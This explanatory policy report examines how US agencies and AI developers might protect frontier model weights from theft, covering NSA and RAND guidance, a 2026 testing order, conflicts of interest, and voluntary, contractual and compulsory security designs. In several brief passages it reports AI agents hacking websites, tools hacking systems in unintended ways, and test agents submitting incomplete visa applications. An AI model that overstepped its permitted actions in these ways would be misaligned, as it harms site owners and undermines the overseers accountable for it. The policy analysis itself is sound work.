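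Finally, the developer should test the rules, for example by asking a trusted engineer to try to steal a dummy file the size of the model. The rules will also annoy staff. If training fails at three in the morning, the engineer on duty may have to wake a security officer before moving the files. An emergency exception would avoid this, but it would also be the first thing a thief would try to exploit.

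RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) covers a whole company in similar detail. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to protect against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considered highly feasible, and RAND says a company could introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. RAND is a private research organisation, and no agency has adopted its proposal as official advice. The controls are also not designed to stop the most capable states, which are the subject of section 6601.

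### Too general, out of date or useful to attackers?

Leading developers such as OpenAI and Google employ people who could have written the 2023 guidelines, so they don't need the NSA to tell them to limit access. General advice is more useful to a new company, or to a security chief who has to persuade colleagues that two-person approval is worth the time. RAND's 262 controls show that more detailed advice is possible, but a control that suits one company's network may be pointless on another's, and a company can implement the whole list without noticing a weakness that isn't on it. The NSA could instead describe a result that a company can test, such as that no one person can copy the weights without setting off an alarm.

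AI also changes faster than the agencies can write guidance. The 2023 guidelines came before companies let AI agents run large parts of their research. Anyone writing a two-person rule now has to specify whether an agent counts as a person. If it does, an intruder who takes over the agent has one of the two approvals. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* describes the April 2024 deployment advice as a call to keep updating security as risks change.

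The agencies revise their guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a list of changes when it expanded the supply-chain guidance with the NSA and six other foreign agencies. The basic advice to limit access also goes out of date slowly. A sensible compromise would be to keep the principles in one document and reissue the technical details every year, but section 6601 leaves updates to the director's discretion.

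Foreign intelligence services can read public guidance too. For much of the advice this hardly matters, because the protections still work when an attacker knows about them. Cryptographers have designed codes since the nineteenth century on the assumption that the enemy knows how they work. Publication matters more when the guidance reveals how a company detects thieves, or which defences fail against a foreign state's best tools. The NSA has strong reasons to keep such details secret.

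The House and Senate bills would have allowed a classified annex alongside an open document. The annex would protect secrets, but the engineer who designs the storage for model weights may not have the clearance to read it. The NSA could put the instruction in the open document and the reason in the annex. For example, it could publicly advise developers to stop relying on a certain kind of network device, and explain only to cleared staff that a foreign service has learned to break into it. The engineer could act on the advice the same day, though the foreign service would still learn something from it.

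## What does each side risk, and should help come with duties?

An AI developer takes a risk by accepting the NSA's help, because the agency also uses the companies' models, wants access to all of them, and has a large say in which ones the government tests before release. The government takes a risk too, because it may share secrets with, and spend public money on, rich companies that neglect their own security. It could reduce that risk by requiring something in return, by contract or by law.

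### The June 2026 testing order

Trump ordered the testing scheme on 2 June 2026, three days before he signed NSPM-11. In Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. The scheme has four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
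2. The NSA director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and several White House officials.
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

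The scheme covers only hacking ability, so a model worth stealing for its skill in chemistry would not qualify unless it could also hack.

Trump called for "insider-risk" and intellectual-property protections for the models that developers hand over, along with rules on confidentiality and use, but left the details to the agencies. A developer would want to know who could access its model, on whose computers, and for what purpose.

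No company has to take part. Trump wrote in the order that nothing in its section on testing authorises a licensing requirement. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes this as a ban on compulsory licensing of new models, but the wording leaves Congress free to require licences. It also leaves room for compulsory security standards, which would govern how a company guards a model rather than whether it may release one.

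Several law firms expect the scheme to grow. Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to features such as the classified tests and a review period before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests it could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. This seems right, because outsiders can't see a secret threshold or tell when it changes.

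Trump also listed protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" among the order's aims, but none of its specific instructions is mainly about that. The closest is an instruction to prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

### The NSA as protector, customer and examiner

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. He didn't name the companies the NSA was talking to or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. "Access" could mean sending questions to a model on the company's computers or running a copy on the agency's. Running a copy on the agency's computers adds to the risk of theft.

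The NSA is already experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos, despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency is using it to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

An agency with these uses for a model has a reason to set the testing threshold low, since that would give it an early look at more models. It may also hesitate to criticise the security of a company whose product it relies on. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

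Software flaws create a harder conflict. Suppose that while helping a developer, NSA staff discover a flaw in its server software, which a Chinese ministry also uses. If the NSA reports the flaw, the software's maker will fix it for everyone, including the ministry. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy on the ministry, but the developer stays exposed. Several agencies take part in the government's procedure for weighing such cases, but the developer does not.

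The NSA has sometimes withheld software flaws from the companies that could fix them. For years it used a Windows flaw to break into foreign computers, and it reportedly told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool it used. North Korean hackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. But the NSA did report another Windows flaw, which Microsoft fixed in January 2020.

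In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama proposed the drastic remedy of moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency, but the government didn't do so. The best argument for keeping offence and defence together is that colleagues who break into foreign networks teach the NSA's defenders which defences fail.

A more modest safeguard would be a written rule barring NSA staff who help a developer from passing what they learn about its systems to colleagues who spy, unless the company agrees. The agency's inspector general could check that they obey it. The "use" requirements in the June order could include such a rule, but the agencies don't appear to have published any.

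### CAISI's testing agreements

Developers had a civilian alternative before the June order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, study their major new models before and after release. CAISI's testers look for dangerous abilities and for flaws in a model's safeguards. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said the testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

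CAISI doesn't spy on or prosecute anyone, so a company risks less by being open with it. But its agreements do little against theft. Its testers assess what a model can do, not whether a foreign service could copy the weights, and it has no foreign intelligence of its own to share.

Trump's June order shifts some of this work towards the NSA. The agencies designing the scheme must consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but the NSA director need not consult it about the threshold. Mitch and colleagues, RAND researchers who compared ways of governing AI security, thought CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better than CAISI, though each had drawbacks. The government could also split the job, with CAISI receiving the model and running the tests while the NSA supplied the classified questions. Fewer intelligence staff would then need access to the model.

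### What companies fear

A company that lets officials inspect its network shows them its unfixed weaknesses, and perhaps its training methods. A government employee could leak this information, or a foreign intelligence service could steal it from the government. The company can reduce the danger by keeping its AI model on its own computers, recording every question government testers ask the model, and limiting access to named people. Testers who need to examine the model's weights directly would have to work on the company's premises.

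A developer that reports a break-in may be giving investigators evidence against itself. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on 17 October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). He was talking about AI agents that hack websites, but a company whose agents did so may also need to tell his agencies about a Chinese intruder. Developers would benefit from the 2015 information-sharing law's limits on regulators, and from a separation like the electricity industry's, where enforcement staff don't see what utilities tell the sharing centre. That separation couldn't protect developers from prosecutors who found the same evidence elsewhere.

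Officials could favour some companies over others, for example by warning one developer about an intruder a week before warning its competitor, or by choosing one company's customers as trusted partners for early access. Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill would forbid favouritism in choosing participants, but only for its own pilot. Agencies could also regularly give the congressional intelligence committees an unpublished list of who received which help and when.

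AI companies could lose foreign customers by cooperating with US intelligence agencies. A German manufacturer, for example, may not want to send its designs to a chatbot whose owner works closely with those agencies. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how the NSA obtained data from American internet companies, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that American cloud companies could lose about $22 billion to $35 billion in foreign sales over three years. That was a forecast, and the effect of the revelations is hard to separate from other changes in the market. A developer could try to reassure customers by publishing the terms of its cooperation, including a promise to keep their conversations out of it, though secret terms would better protect intelligence sources.

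### What the government fears

The government's oldest worry is that a company will reveal a secret source. Tear lines and cleared staff reduce the risk, but the hardest case is a spy on the company's own security team, because a warning about the foreign service would go straight to someone who works for it. Agencies could vet the few people who receive warnings more thoroughly than anyone else, and stop sharing with a company that leaks.

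Officials may also object to giving free services to companies that can easily pay for commercial testers. Mitch and colleagues argue that some government testers offer more than commercial ones, because they use classified intelligence to imitate particular foreign states and can keep an attack going for much longer. CISA's testers once spent eight months on a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. It would be fair for developers to pay the full cost of such government tests, as participating utilities pay most of the cost of the electricity programme.

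If a developer expects the NSA to spot intruders, it may spend less on its own defences. The government could refuse to help until the developer meets a minimum standard, such as RAND's Security Level 3. But refusing would leave careless developers more exposed, and if a foreign state stole their model weights, the theft would harm others too.

The conditions should therefore depend on the kind of help. An agency that knows a foreign service is inside a developer's network should warn the developer, regardless of the developer's security record. Long tests and staff vetting are expensive and in short supply, so the agency can reasonably reserve them for companies that have done their share of the security work.

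### What made rules work in other industries

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in seven sets of American security rules, though their overview lists an eighth, for cloud services sold to federal agencies. Officials or industry groups created most of these rules because companies under competitive pressure spent too little on security.

| Rules for | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The power grid | The standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them |
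| Health records | The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose |
| Cloud services for agencies | Approvals took so long that some agencies used services without one |
| Payment cards | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Chemical plants | Officials didn't update the cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years |

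Mitch and colleagues concluded that successful rules need someone in charge with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, independent checks, and consequences for companies that don't comply. Where one of these is weak, fewer companies comply. The power grid shows how much consequences matter. The industry's own standards body asked for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise companies.

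Independent checks matter because even well-meaning companies overrate their own security. The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample, it found many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors' self-assessments had failed in much the same way.

The researchers found no single best way to write the requirements. A rule that says exactly what to do is easy to check, but it can be pointless in some places. For example, door locks would protect a university chemistry building on an open campus better than a required fence would. A rule that sets only the result lets companies choose how to achieve it, but somebody must then judge whether each company's plan is good enough. Result-based rules probably suit the difficult protections better, because AI developers' systems differ widely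 and change often.

Punishment was rare in all these industries. Regulators usually gave a company a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them, and reserved fines for serious or repeated failures. Companies also complied better when they had helped write the rules and when small companies didn't face the same demands as large ones.

These findings are better evidence about compliance than about security. The researchers wrote that too little public data exists to show which rules protect companies best. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

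### Three designs

The table uses the ratings that Mitch and colleagues gave their versions of three designs: cooperation without obligations, approval for government use, and standards enforced by law. Agencies could offer help under any of the three.

| | Voluntary help | Help in return for contract duties | Compulsory standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that choose to take part | Companies that sell to the government | Every developer of high-risk models |
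| If a company ignores the requirements | There are none to ignore | It loses its approval or contract | Deadlines, fines, a halt to training |
| Security achieved | Low | Medium | High |
| Likely compliance | Low | Medium | High |
| Burden on industry | Low | Medium | High |

#### Voluntary help

The Trump administration argues for voluntary help. In the June order, Trump credited America's lead in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Voluntary help can also start at once and change quickly, and a company is more likely to follow advice it asked for than advice forced on it.

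The main objection, which Mitch and colleagues made to self-regulation, is that competitors can save money by spending less on security. The companies that most need help may also be the least likely to ask for it. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the approach is working. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

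An industry body could strengthen the voluntary approach by setting standards and certifying members that meet them. Joining would be optional, but members would have to accept outside audits, and the body could publish the names of those that failed. Mitch and colleagues rated the resulting security "Medium-low". Members would know the technology better than officials do, but would have an incentive to favor standards they could easily meet.

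#### Help in return for contract duties

Under this design, a developer that wants government business must first meet security requirements. In RAND's version, the office that approves cloud services for federal agencies would also approve AI developers at three levels, depending on how sensitive the government's data was. The company would hire an accredited outside assessor, report incidents, and renew its approval about every two years. The government could offer the NSA's services as a further reward.

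The best argument for attaching security duties to government contracts is that both sides get something. The government has a clear right to set conditions for what it buys, and officials could use existing purchasing rules without waiting for a new law. Congress took this route in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which requires security rules for AI systems that the Pentagon buys.

A developer can turn down contracts that carry these duties, an objection Mitch and colleagues also raise. If the duties cost it more than the contracts are worth, it will sell only to the public, and its weights will be no safer. Officials would be tempted to relax the duties to keep their suppliers. A company can also lose its contracts, and the security help that comes with them, for reasons unrelated to spying, as Anthropic did. The agencies should therefore offer a security agreement that doesn't depend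 on sales.

#### Compulsory standards

Congress could instead require every developer of high-risk models to protect them. Mitch and colleagues sketch a law that would put a strengthened CAISI in charge. It would sort developers into three groups by the computing power they used to train a model. Those that used more than 10^26 operations would have to plan how to stop foreign states, undergo regular audits, and submit to test attacks by government hackers. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The law would also protect staff who reported violations.

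A company that failed would normally get 30 to 90 days to fix the problem. In the researchers' example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer earning $20 billion a year would reach its limit, $400 million, after 78 days. The regulator could also stop the company from training new models until it complied.

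The argument for compulsion is strongest if stolen models could cause a catastrophe. The developer would lose some sales, but the public would bear most of the harm, so the developer has too little reason to pay for protection. Governments regulate nuclear plants for the same reason. A law would also address the objection about competitors, at least within the United States, because American rivals would have the same duties.

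Trump's objection to burdensome regulation applies most strongly here. Mitch and colleagues add that strict rules could shut out small companies, slow large ones, and help Chinese developers that don't face the same demands. Companies might also do only what inspectors check. A law also would not create the missing hardware that RAND's highest security level requires. A sensible law would set that level as a goal and require what companies can already do.

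#### What RAND recommended

Mitch and colleagues left the choice of design open, writing that it should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think advanced AI could become and whether the market gives companies enough reason to protect it. Strict standards may be justified if catastrophe seems possible, but otherwise lighter schemes may be enough.

The researchers were more specific about cooperation. They recommended that NIST work with industry to write technical standards for protecting weights. They had compared 126 protective measures with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several, such as limits on how fast a model's output can leave. They wanted one agency to be the developers' main contact, because interviewees complained about the number of agencies and about information they couldn't use. They also said that intelligence agencies should include threats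 to AI developers among their ranked collection priorities, and that the government should offer test attacks and help with vetting.

They also described a small duty that could come with every warning. An agency writes a tear line about, for example, a campaign of fake emails, and the lead agency sends it to the developers. Each developer searches its records and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies, which can then send more detail to the companies that were hit. Searching and reporting takes a developer a few hours, and the agencies learn whether their warning was any good, so this seems a reasonable condition even for free help.

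The best first requirement to impose on AI companies would be a duty to report stolen weights. The contractors' 72-hour rule probably doesn't cover such thefts. Reporting them would be a small burden and wouldn't restrict how companies run their networks, and it would give the government the facts it needs to decide whether stricter rules are worth the greater burden.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

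The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is one of the voluntary designs. Trump called the companies' commitments "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them in court. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their AI systems work as designed. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking other people's systems in unintended ways.

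These commitments concern harm that AI systems do, and none of the reported terms mentions foreign theft. A company could keep all its commitments and still let a spy steal its weights. According to AP, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. An auditor who examined those controls might check who can copy the weights, but only if the company included this in the audit.

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It doesn't appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026.

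The Force's instructions bear more directly on theft than the accord does. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other system failures". These breaches could include a foreign state hacking a developer. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will consider how the government could respond better under its existing powers, which might avoid a long wait for Congress.

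Clayton's public remarks have mostly been about errors by AI systems rather than attacks on AI companies. In October he called incident reporting by companies a central priority and gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing. MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering making such reporting compulsory. If it does, the requirement should also cover stolen model weights and foreign attempts to recruit staff. Otherwise a company would have to report incomplete forms submitted by its agents but might not have to report that a foreign service had stolen its best model.

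The Force also brings together officials whose roles worry the companies. Clayton is one of the officials Trump told to offer developers help under NSPM-11, and he is also recommending what duties they should have. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court for misleading customers about their security. Michael's department is fighting one of the developers over its contracts. Because the Force includes people responsible for both help and duties, it could design a fair exchange between the two. But a company will probably be careful about what it tells these officials.

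### Too few specialists

All three designs need officials who understand both AI and foreign spies, and the government has few of them. Mitch and colleagues list this shortage among the main weaknesses of government-led rules, because officials who don't follow the technology can't keep the requirements up to date. Their compulsory design would need a new staff of AI security experts, analysts and inspectors. CISA would be an obvious source of testers, but it is short of staff.

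Pay is part of the problem, because most federal specialists can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, which is roughly where AI companies' salaries for counter-intelligence jobs begin. In June Trump ordered the personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for about two years. That would help, but an official who expects to apply for a job at a developer next year may be reluctant to give it a bad report. A ban on joining a company soon after inspecting it would reduce this conflict of interest, but would also make the government job less attractive.

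The shortage is easier to manage because there are few leading developers. An AI regulator could know every large developer well, whereas the health department has to oversee more than a million organisations. But if one government team needed eight months to test each company thoroughly, it would take four years to test the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the first results would be badly out of date by the end. Three teams could finish in 16 months.

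Private assessors could do some of the routine checks, as they do for payment cards and cloud services. They would need close supervision, because under RAND's contract design the developer would choose its own assessor. Each assessor would also learn the developer's security weaknesses, so a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit someone at the assessor than at the developer.
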